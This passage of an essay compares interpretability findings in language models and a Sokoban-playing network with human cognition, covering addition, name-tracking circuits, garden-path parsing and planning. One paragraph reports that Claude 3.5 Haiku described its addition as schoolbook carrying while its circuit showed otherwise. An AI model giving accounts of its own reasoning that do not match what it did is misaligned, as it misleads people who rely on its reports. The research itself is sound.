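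Close carries are a better test, because the column method carries a 1 whether the ones total 10 or 18. A person might forget the carry in either case, but larger sums are harder, so 9 + 9 should if anything cause more trouble than 6 + 4. The models tested by Bie and colleagues had particular difficulty with totals of 10. This pattern differs from the faulty procedures in BUGGY, which apply a wrong rule consistently, and suggests that these models were judging whether a quantity had crossed a threshold. Human carrying may not be all-or-nothing either. In *To Carry or Not to Carry* (2010), Elise Klein and colleagues found that the difficulty of two-digit sums depends on both the size of the ones total and whether it requires a carry.

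When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had arrived at 95, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the attribution graph for the answer showed the same parallel paths as before. They explain the mismatch by suggesting that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shaped its circuits for adding separately.

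People's reports can be wrong too. Kim Uittenhove, Catherine Thevenot and Pierre Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast Automated Counting Procedures in Addition Problem Solving*, argue that adults solve very small sums by a rapid count that they mistake for remembering. Other psychologists dispute this. Elizabeth Kirk and Mark Ashcraft showed in *Telling Stories* (2001) that the wording of the instructions changes how often adults report remembering an answer. So a mistaken report does not by itself distinguish the model from a person. But researchers can check reports against other evidence. When Siegler's children said they had counted up to the answer, their times rose with the smaller number, which fits their reports. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 did not match its circuit.

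## Do language models pick out names and parse sentences the way readers do?

Children learn a standard method of addition at school, which is the obvious human procedure to compare with a model's. Readers aren't taught how to work out who receives a drink in a sentence, so psychologists have had to infer the process, mostly from how long readers spend on each word.

Most readers would expect "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect-object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. The circuit of 26 attention heads that they traced in GPT-2 small is one of the most studied in any language model.

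### From a repeated name to an answer

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit's algorithm in three steps:

1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They sorted the heads into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
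| Duplicate-token | 3 | The second "John" | Find the first "John" and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Find the same position using the previous-token heads' record |
| Inhibition | 4 | The final "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of that name |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
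| Backup name mover | 8 | The final "to" | Copy the right name if the name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find how the classes of heads connect. For example, when they replaced the inhibition heads' signal to the name movers with one from a sentence about three other people, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

Further patching by Wang and colleagues showed that the inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and that the position matters more. Changing the position recorded by the duplicate-token and induction heads did at least 88% as much damage as patching the inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping the position did less than 8% as much. In this sentence, step 2 is therefore closer to "ignore the fourth word" than to "ignore John", a detail the three-step summary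 leaves out.

The negative name movers are harder to explain, because they lower the model's score for the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they reduce the penalty for confident mistakes. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, a faithfulness of about 97%, compared with 87% for the full circuit. But the smaller circuit did worse than the full one when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads.

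The circuit also omits the MLPs. The model could still do the task when Wang and colleagues disabled any one MLP other than the first, but it failed when they disabled all the later ones together. The three steps therefore describe what the attention heads do with help from MLPs that nobody had explained.

### Sentences that should break the algorithm

If both names occur twice, step 2 removes both and leaves nothing to output. When Wang and colleagues created this situation by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%. Repetition matters, as the algorithm implies, but the model still ranked the right name higher in more than three-quarters of the cases where the algorithm gives no answer.

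Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated why. They added one or two sentences about Mary and measured the logit difference between the right and wrong names:

| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
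| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the faithfulness test, which disables everything outside the circuit. In Wang's sentences only John's name was repeated, so the circuit included a path from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from a second "Mary". When Mary's name was repeated too, the test disabled the paths that would have detected it, so the circuit detected only John's repetition and correctly answered "Mary".

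Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that explain the full model's behavior on the new sentences. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections for the second "Mary" and 10 more for the third. With these connections, the circuits achieved about 77% of the model's performance.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises well. That is true of the heads but not of the three-step algorithm. On these sentences the model receives evidence against both names. Some inhibition heads attend to the two about equally, and others attend mostly to the second "John". The model also did better when Mary came first in the sentence, and one early head attended mainly to whatever followed the first name. A better version of step 2 would lower the score of each repeated name by an amount that depends on where the name occurs. Nainani and colleagues have not worked out how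 the model sets those amounts.

### The same heads in other tasks, and other models

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found a similar circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium. The paper then tested that model on a different task, giving the colour of a pencil after reading about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter.

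The name task and the colour task shared 25 of the 32 heads in the circuit. In both, a repeated word determines what the mover heads copy. A repeated "John" steers them away from John, while a repeated "pencil" steers them towards a colour. The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours and did not help. The model always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time.

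Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and a negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. That gain is limited evidence because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. The mover heads then attended less to those colours, as expected from the name circuit. This is better evidence, and it suggests that inhibiting and copying form a unit that the model can use for more than names.

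Later results are more mixed. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the name task in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for example by adding a third person or using the passive. They used an automatic method to find a circuit for each version and tested it on another version. In 3 of the 21 pairs of versions, each circuit worked on the other's sentences. In 14 pairs only one did, and in 4 neither did. This is compatible with Nainani's result, since the same heads can be connected differently, but it means that the task may have several circuits rather than one. A high faithfulness score would not reveal this. When Rai and colleagues mixed two unrelated tasks, the method returned a single circuit that was about as faithful on each task as a circuit found for that task alone.

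In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) notes that tracing individual heads has not generalised to larger models, and looks for coarser structure. In six models with up to 32 billion parameters, Schiffman found small sets of directions in the activations at two places, the repeated name and the final token. Keeping only these directions preserved the model's choice of name, reversing them at either place reversed the choice, and removing them at both places left the choice near chance. When a swap was made at the repeated name, a linear map predicted 61–87% of the resulting change at the final token. A map borrowed from another model still predicted 60% on average.

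This is good evidence that the models share a sequence of two intermediate states. The restriction to linear directions makes it more convincing, because Sutter and colleagues could match an algorithm for this task perfectly to untrained networks when they used more flexible mappings. But different algorithms could produce the same sequence, because the two states don't specify how a model detects the repetition.

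Much simpler networks can also do a version of the task in which symbols replace the words. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari trained a network with one layer and two attention heads that gets every case right. A person who answers "Mary" could be using either network's method or a different one.

### How readers find the right person

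*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the match between language models and human language processing as partial. Much of the evidence it cites compares a model's activations with brain activity, which doesn't establish that the two process language in the same steps. Psycholinguists have more directly studied the steps readers take, using sentences very similar to Wang's.

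*Semantic Relations Cause Interference in Spoken Language Comprehension* describes a repeated-name penalty, in which people read a repeated name more slowly than a pronoun when it refers to the most prominent person in the discourse. For example, the second "John" in "John went to the store after John" is awkward, and "he" would be better.

Repeating a name seems to cause readers less difficulty when the person was first mentioned alongside someone else. Swaab, Camblin and Gordon (2004) recorded brain responses to the repeated "John" in sentences like the one above and in "John and Mary went to the store after John". *Additive Effects of Repetition and Predictability during Comprehension* reports that in studies of this kind, the repeated name produces a larger N400 when the person was mentioned alone. The N400 is a brain response that tends to be larger when a word is harder to fit into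 its context. The usual explanation is that John is less prominent as half of a pair, so naming him again is natural.

Reading times also suggest that people treat the pair as a unit. *Processing of Reference and the Structure of Language* (Gordon, Hendrick and colleagues, 1999) reports five experiments in which readers could refer back more easily to someone introduced by a main part of the sentence than to one member of a phrase like "Mary and John". *Accessing singular antecedents in conjoined phrases* (Albrecht and Clifton, 1998) reports that sentences took longer to read when a pronoun referred to one person in such a pair.

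Readers' responses to a repeated name therefore depend on its place in the sentence structure. The duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small seem less selective, since they also match repeated tokens in random strings. People may have a similar process, because repeating a word usually makes the N400 smaller. The penalty for repeating a lone "John" would then arise when discourse structure overrides the benefit of repetition.

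None of these studies compared human readers with the circuit. They measured what happens at the second "John", while the circuit accounts for the later choice of a recipient. Readers also have a grammatical reason to rule John out, unrelated to how often his name occurs. If John gives himself a drink, English requires "himself", so a name after "to" should refer to someone else.

A psychologist could test the two explanations by adding "Mary was happy" before the last clause and timing people as they read "Mary" at the end. If readers suppress repeated names, as GPT-2 small does, the extra mention should slow them down. If they only exclude the giver, it should not, and it might help by making Mary more prominent. As in Sternberg's experiment, response times would be more useful than errors, because few adults would complete the sentence with "John". The circuit predicts the direction of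 the effect but not its size, because it gives no way to convert logits into milliseconds.

### Sentences with two readings

Psychologists have more developed theories about garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards the wrong structure. Most people who read "After the politician signed the bill" assume that the politician signed the bill. If the next word is "was", then "the bill" must instead be the subject of a new clause, and readers slow down.

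According to serial theories, people build one structure at a time and have to revise it when it fails. In parallel theories, they keep several structures in mind, give each a different weight, and shift the weights as more words arrive. Theorists also disagree about whether readers revise by repairing the structure they have or by analysing the words again.

After decades of measuring reading times, researchers have not settled whether readers consider one structure of an ambiguous sentence at a time or several at once, partly because averages hide what happens each time someone reads a sentence. Suppose readers consider only one structure at a time but choose the wrong one 70% of the time. Their average slowdown could be the same as that of readers who always keep both structures and give the wrong one a weight of 70%. In a language model, researchers can check whether both structures are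 present in a single forward pass.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, did this mainly in Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter research model. They found features with sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct a component's output instead of replacing the component. For "After the politician signed the bill", they compared the probability of a comma, which fits the first reading, with that of "was", which fits the second, and selected the features that most affected the difference.

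Many of these features, especially in the early layers, detect single words, including "the", which is no evidence for either reading. Later layers have features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. Switching on the subject features at "bill" and switching off the object features, along with similar changes to the clause features, reversed the model's preference. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

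Features for both readings were active on ambiguous sentences. On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active, which would be impossible if each sentence activated features for only one reading. Probes that estimate the grammatical relation between "signed" and "bill" also gave both readings a moderate probability. The model looks more like a parallel parser than a serial one.

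There are two reasons for caution. In most parallel theories, people keep whole structures in mind, whereas these features stand for separate properties, so a subject feature and a clause-end feature that are both active need not belong to one stored analysis. The list of features is also far from complete, so the interventions show that the features matter but do not give the full procedure. On a faithfulness scale where 1 is ideal, the circuits scored 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for the other, which means the selected features alone produced much too little of the model's preference in the first case and far too much in the second.

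### After the misleading part

Readers can hold on to a misreading after they finish a sentence. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", people often answer yes to "Did the boy feed the chicken?", although the sentence means that someone fed the chicken to the boy. Language models make comparable mistakes. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, asked people and many models such questions and found that some models' results correlated highly with human comprehension. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) extended the comparison to other hard sentences. People averaged at most 41.7% correct on each type.

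Similar mistakes may have different causes. Hanna and Mueller studied how Gemma-2-2b, a larger model that answered 71% to 83% of these questions correctly, produces its answers. Almost none of the features that shaped its predictions during the sentence affected its answer, so it did not seem to repair its earlier analysis. They also found no new grammatical features, which they would expect to see if the model had analysed the sentence again. The most important features favoured "Yes" or "No", and many respond to phrases such as "Of course". However, the method finds only features that affect the answer, so it could miss a revision that the answer didn't depend on.

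People seem to do something more when they reach the word that rules out their first reading. The main evidence comes from surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability. A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. According to surprisal theory, each extra bit adds the same amount of reading time. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) reanalysed a study of 2,000 readers in which one type of garden-path sentence slowed readers by over 300 milliseconds. GPT-2's surprisal rose by only about 4 bits, which predicts a slowdown of 8 milliseconds at the rate of 2 milliseconds per bit estimated from ordinary sentences.

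One possible explanation is that people keep fewer readings in mind than models do. A made-up example illustrates why this is not enough. Suppose the wrong reading has a weight of 0.9 and gives "was" a probability of 0.001, while the right one has a weight of 0.1 and gives it 0.2. The overall probability is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

or 5.6 bits of surprisal. A reader who had dropped the right reading would have 0.001, or 10 bits. The difference is worth about 9 milliseconds. To add 300 milliseconds, surprisal would have to rise by 150 bits, making the word about 10⁴⁵ times less probable.

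Timkey and colleagues tested the explanation with networks that build explicit grammatical structures as they predict words, which let them limit how many structures each network kept. Keeping only between 2 and 10 structures increased the predicted slowdown, but it stayed far below the human one, even when the researchers removed every structure consistent with the right reading. Tighter limits also made the predictions worse for ordinary sentences. The researchers conclude that prediction alone can't explain the slowdown and that readers probably also reanalyse the sentence. Their earlier eye-tracking work supports this. Surprisal explained the slowdown when readers carried on, but greatly underpredicted how often they went back to reread.

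A standard transformer can't go back in the same way. Later positions can use what it computed at "signed", but it can't recompute that position after reading "was". Even if people and models both keep two readings open, they have different operations available when one fails.

A psychologist could test Hanna and Mueller's description of the ambiguous stage, because it concerns what happens on individual occasions. If readers always keep both readings open, a context that favors the second reading should shorten the delay at "was" slightly every time. If they choose one reading each time, the same context should make long delays rarer but no shorter. The average delay could be the same in both cases, so the psychologist would have to compare the distributions of reading times.

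## Do networks plan ahead, and do they plan as people do?

Garden-path sentences show what happens when a reader has to revise an early decision. Rhyming couplets raise the question of whether a writer chooses a word well before writing it. A language model produces one token per forward pass, so it could write most of the second line without preparing for the rhyme and then find a word that fits. It could also choose the last word first and write a line that leads to it, and the couplet might be the same either way.

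### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that

1. causes the model to produce it at least two tokens later (forward planning), and
2. causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

A successful probe does not show that either condition is met. If a model always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model would have nothing to plan. The first condition alone is not enough either. After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would have written "is" in between anyway.

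### A rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun, and these later promoted the final word. The researchers had expected the graph to show the model finding a rhyme when it reached the end of the line.

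When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. A similar intervention at each of the other tokens did not change the last word. The "rabbit" features also affected earlier words by promoting features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. This example therefore meets both conditions.

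Lindsey and colleagues then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, and usually wrote a sensible line around it. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night" without the injection and "Upon the meadow's verdant green" with "green" injected. This shows that the model can write towards a word that researchers put at the line break, but it is weaker evidence that the model usually puts one there itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their transcoder missed the features.

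### Planning in open models

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so other researchers have looked for planning in models they can inspect. Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They first tested whether the models plan one word ahead. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so a model needs to have "accountant" ready when it chooses between "a" and "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

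Hanna and Ameisen changed the strength of features for the planned word, such as "accountant". Setting them to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had got wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", the models' default. The changes had much weaker effects when the researchers held all other features fixed, so most of the influence passed through intermediate features rather than acting on "an" directly.

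The smaller models sometimes computed an upcoming word but did not choose the words before it to fit. For example, when asked how many dogs remained after four of five had left, they could get the number right but wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen tested longer-range planning by giving the models 985 first lines of couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. In its typical circuit, features near the end of the second line indicate that the line is about to finish. The model then attends to the end of the first line and copies features for the sound of the rhyme. When the researchers replaced those features at the end of the first line with features for a different sound, the two largest models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

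To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen took second lines that the model had written with and without steering towards a new rhyme, and removed the last word of each. They then had the model complete both sets of lines while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered lines to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have ended them with that rhyme more often than the unsteered lines. It did so about equally often for both, so they found little sign of backward planning.

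Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for another rhyme. When they added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at the last word of a new first line, the rhyme changed in every model, and the words before it often changed too. One model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" before the change and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" after it.

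To test for backward planning, researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to supply the missing word. All the models supplied a word with the right rhyme more often than chance. Given lines written under the intervention, they supplied the new rhyme about as often as they supplied the original rhyme for ordinary lines.

### Is there a plan at the line break?

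Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where 14 models from three families hold the information that determines the rhyme. They replaced the activations at one token of the first line with those from a line with a different rhyme, and counted how often the model used the other rhyme. The percentages below come from five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each, and replace the activations at all layers:

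| Model | Rhyme word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. When Ma and Rui replaced that model's state one layer at a time, the rhyme depended on the rhyme word in the early layers and on the line break from around layer 30. Replacing the whole state at the best single layer produced the other rhyme 63% of the time. Patching only the path from the rhyme word to the line break through five attention heads produced it 57% of the time, so these heads carry most of the information. The exact figures are uncertain because the rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs.

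Maar and colleagues also found clear effects at the line break in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. Llama-3.1-70B is far larger than either but shows no such effect, so size can't be the whole explanation.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) at first reported a planning site like Claude 3.5 Haiku's in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one prompt, injecting a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from almost zero to 0.457, but only at the prompt's last token. According to a July 2026 correction, that token is not the line break, and the line break has no causal effect in these models. The prompt already contained the whole line except its last word, so the intervention changed the next word. The result therefore does not meet Hanna and Ameisen's first condition and provides little evidence about planning.

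### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about where researchers intervened. Changing the activations at the rhyme word may only amount to changing the model's input. A model that doesn't use that word until the end of the second line would also switch to the new rhyme. An effect from intervening at the line break is better evidence of a plan, because a line break has no sound, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from elsewhere.

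The tests of backward planning also differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt and continued to steer the model, and either could hide a modest effect of the second line's wording. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive, but it also counts preparation that starts late in the second line. For example, "Bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely regardless of how the line began.

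Both sets of results fit a model that prepares for the rhyme over the last few words of a line. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry rhyme information to the second line. In four examples, these heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. They attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but affect the output mainly near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few couplets in which Qwen-3 14B activated a feature for a specific word early enough to prepare a phrase such as "in the night". This counts as planning, but over a shorter distance than in Claude 3.5 Haiku's poem.

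The content of the plan may also matter. In Qwen-3, the features at the end of the first line mostly stand for sounds, while those in Claude 3.5 Haiku stand for whole words. A sound such as "-ayed" hardly restricts the words before it, unlike a whole word such as "rabbit". Planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family, so we can infer little about much larger models from the weak planning at 14 billion parameters.

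### How a network plans in Sokoban

The couplet studies can show that a plan exists, but they explain little about how a network chooses between plans. Researchers understand this choice much better in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a network that had learned to solve ten-by-ten levels with four boxes. Training rewarded it for placing boxes and penalised every step, but gave it no planning procedure. The network is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one move to the next. It runs each of its three layers three times before every move. Its state includes 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of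 the grid.

In 59 of these channels, the numbers represent future moves. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, it will go right. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two, a "down" channel is high on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel is high on the next two. Other channels do the same for the player's moves. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, separate long-term channels hold the later move until the first box has passed.

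The researchers tested this by erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Editing the box channels changed the network's next action to a chosen alternative in 86% of cases.

The network builds a plan using kernels, small tables of weights that it applies to each square and its neighbours:

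1. **Start.** Some kernels detect boxes, targets and the player, and mark a few likely moves next to them.
2. **Extend.** Other kernels lengthen each marked path by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so paths mostly turn only when they can't go on.
3. **Prune.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The kernels that extended a path carry these numbers back along it, which erases its last few steps and lets another route develop.
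4. **Choose.** If two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

Suppose a box on square 1 of a corridor has to reach a target on square 6. It needs a push to the right on each of squares 1 to 5. If the network starts by marking squares 1 and 5, it can next mark 2 and 4, and then 3, where the two paths meet. Extending the path from only one end would take twice as many steps.

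Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated the last step with a box that had two equally good routes. The network represented both at first, but the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes remained active. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and it does not seem to measure their length. The researchers used this tendency to favor the route that connects first to make the network take a longer one.

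In an earlier study of the same network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that it generates several plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value. They found none, though with low confidence. The later work shows that alternative routes exist side by side, but the network chooses between them through competition on individual squares rather than by predicting where each complete plan would lead and comparing the results.

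### Pacing

The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles in levels of medium difficulty, most of which began within the first five steps. They argue that training reinforces these cycles because each extra step lets the network run its layers again before it makes a push it can't undo.

Several results support this. The plan a probe read from the network was less accurate at the start of a cycle than at comparable moments elsewhere, and it improved faster during the cycle, growing by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37 outside cycles. The researchers also showed the network the starting position for six extra steps before letting it move. This removed about 75% of the early cycles and raised the success rate by 4.7%. The benefit was larger for levels with longer solutions.

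They also retrained the network with an option to stand still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The network then replaced many of its circular walks with standing still, and the total number of steps spent on the two stayed roughly the same. A less penalized way to wait should not have replaced the cycles if they were merely mistakes. A few cycles remained, so some probably are mistakes.

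### How far ahead speakers prepare their words

People also have to prepare words before they say them. Mark Smith and Linda Wheeldon, in *High Level Processing Scope in Spoken Sentence Production* (1999), asked speakers to describe moving pictures. The speakers took longer to begin sentences such as "The dog and the foot move above the kite" than sentences such as "The dog moves above the foot and the kite". Both sentences name the same objects, so the delay suggests that speakers prepare the first phrase more fully than the rest before they start.

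Speakers seem to choose words further ahead than they prepare the words' sounds. In *Lexical Access in Phrase and Sentence Production* (1996), Antje Meyer had people name two pictures in a phrase such as "the arrow and the bag" while they heard a distracting word. A word related in meaning to either noun delayed them. A word that sounded like the first noun sped them up, but one that sounded like the second did not. Meyer concluded that by the time they began to speak, speakers had usually selected both nouns but prepared the sound of only the first.

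How far ahead people plan also depends on how much time they have. Fernanda Ferreira and Benjamin Swets, in *How Incremental Is Language Production?* (2002), asked people to answer sums in sentences such as "The answer is fifty-eight". Without a deadline, harder sums delayed the start of the sentence but did not make it take longer to say, so people had apparently found the answer before they spoke. Under a deadline, harder sums also made the sentence take longer to say, which suggests that people did some of the calculation while speaking.

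The choice between "a" and "an" allows a closer comparison between people and Qwen-3. In *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances* (1971), the linguist Victoria Fromkin reported that someone who meant to say "an eating marathon" said "a meeting arathon". The article matched the misplaced "m" rather than the planned word "eating". People therefore seem to choose the form of the article after they have put the sounds in order. Qwen-3 has to output "an" before it produces any part of "accountant", and it uses features for "accountant" to choose the article.

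These experiments show that speakers often prepare only a phrase or so ahead. But none of them involved rhyme, which gives a writer a reason to choose a sound well in advance, so they can't show whether a poet would pick "rabbit" before writing the rest of the line.

### How deeply people search in games

Board games give better evidence about how people compare possible futures. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, each trying to get four in a row. They fitted a computer model to each player's moves. The model estimates the value of a position from simple patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and then examines possible continuations.

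The model uses best-first search, always exploring the line of play that currently looks best. Suppose one move has an estimated value of 2.3 and another 1.8. The model first evaluates the opponent's replies to the first move. If the best reply lowers the move's value to 0.3, the model switches to the second move. It also prunes moves with low estimated values and sometimes misses a pattern, as a distracted person might.

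When 40 people played each other, the model predicted 40.8% of the moves it had not been fitted to, far more than chance. The size of its search also correlated with how long people took to move (0.35 on average), and the squares its search covered correlated with where ten other players looked (0.54).

The fitted search depth was between four and six moves, counting both players' turns. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn that this probably overstates how far people plan in detail. The model often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing, and a version of the model that stops sooner gives lower estimates. Players' own accounts also suggested a smaller number. Changes in depth are more informative than the absolute depth. Over five sessions of practice, 30 players came to search deeper and overlook fewer patterns, and depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a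 mobile version of the game.

In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They searched deeper when they had more time, but did not play better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of deeper search.

### Comparing the plans

The clearest difference is in the direction of search. The Sokoban network searches forwards from the start and backwards from the goal, while the model of human players only searches forwards. This may be because Sokoban players can see where every box has to end up, whereas a win at four-in-a-row can take many forms. People do work backwards when the goal is specific. Jill Larkin and colleagues reported in *Expert and Novice Performance in Solving Physics Problems* (1980) that novices tend to start from the quantity they have to find, while experts tend to work forwards from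 what they know. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the goal influences earlier words, but there is no evidence that the model works out the line backwards from its last word.

Planning depth is harder to compare. A probe predicted over 90% of the Sokoban network's box moves 50 steps ahead, while people playing four-in-a-row are estimated to plan four to six moves ahead. But the network doesn't necessarily plan ten times as far, because a step in Sokoban isn't equivalent to a move in four-in-a-row. A long corridor in Sokoban may leave only one sensible move at each step, while each move in four-in-a-row has many alternatives and depends on an opponent.

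Both the network and the human model abandon unpromising options, but for different reasons. The network erases a path when part of it is blocked or when a stronger path competes with it. The human model drops a move when it gives the resulting position a low value. Pruning is also one of the less certain parts of the account of human planning. Van Opheusden and colleagues compared their model with 22 alternatives and concluded that valuing positions by patterns, searching a tree of moves and overlooking patterns were essential. They did not include pruning among the essential components.

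Extra time lengthens plans in both the network and the human model, but through different steps. Each further run of the network's layers can extend every path on the board at once, while the human model examines one more position. The human model's correlation with response times is some evidence that people do something similar, but not strong evidence that they consider one position at a time. As in Sternberg's task, a parallel process with limited capacity could also take longer when there is more to consider.

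## Does a circuit establish which algorithm the network runs?

Every comparison so far between a network's steps and a person's has depended on a circuit. Some of those circuits turned out to be incomplete or mislabelled, which better experiments could fix. More fundamentally, even a circuit that passes all the usual tests may not establish which algorithm the network runs.

### Which level does a circuit belong to?

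*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places circuits and activation patching at Marr's implementation level because these methods resemble those of neuroscience. Activation patching, which replaces an activation to see what changes, is like optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control chosen nerve cells. The paper assigns the algorithmic level to methods from cognitive psychology, such as analysing a model's errors or asking it how similar two things are.

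In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), Adam Davies and Ashkan Khakzar distinguish research on what a network represents from research on the operations it performs on those representations. A description at Marr's algorithmic level consists of both representations and operations, so on this view at least some circuit findings belong at that level.

Ku and colleagues classify methods by Marr's levels, while Davies and Khakzar classify findings. Marr's levels are levels of description, so a study's level depends on what it finds. Sternberg, for example, recorded when people pulled a lever, which is a physical event, and drew a conclusion about an algorithm. Ku and colleagues partly accept this point, since they say neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels.

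Whether a circuit description specifies an algorithm depends on how much it includes. A list of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit, each with its layer and number, describes only the implementation. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so such a list doesn't help researchers find the corresponding heads in another model. Trott examined nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of research models. Heads that attend to the preceding token appeared at about the same stage of training in all the runs, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their positions varied much more than their timing.

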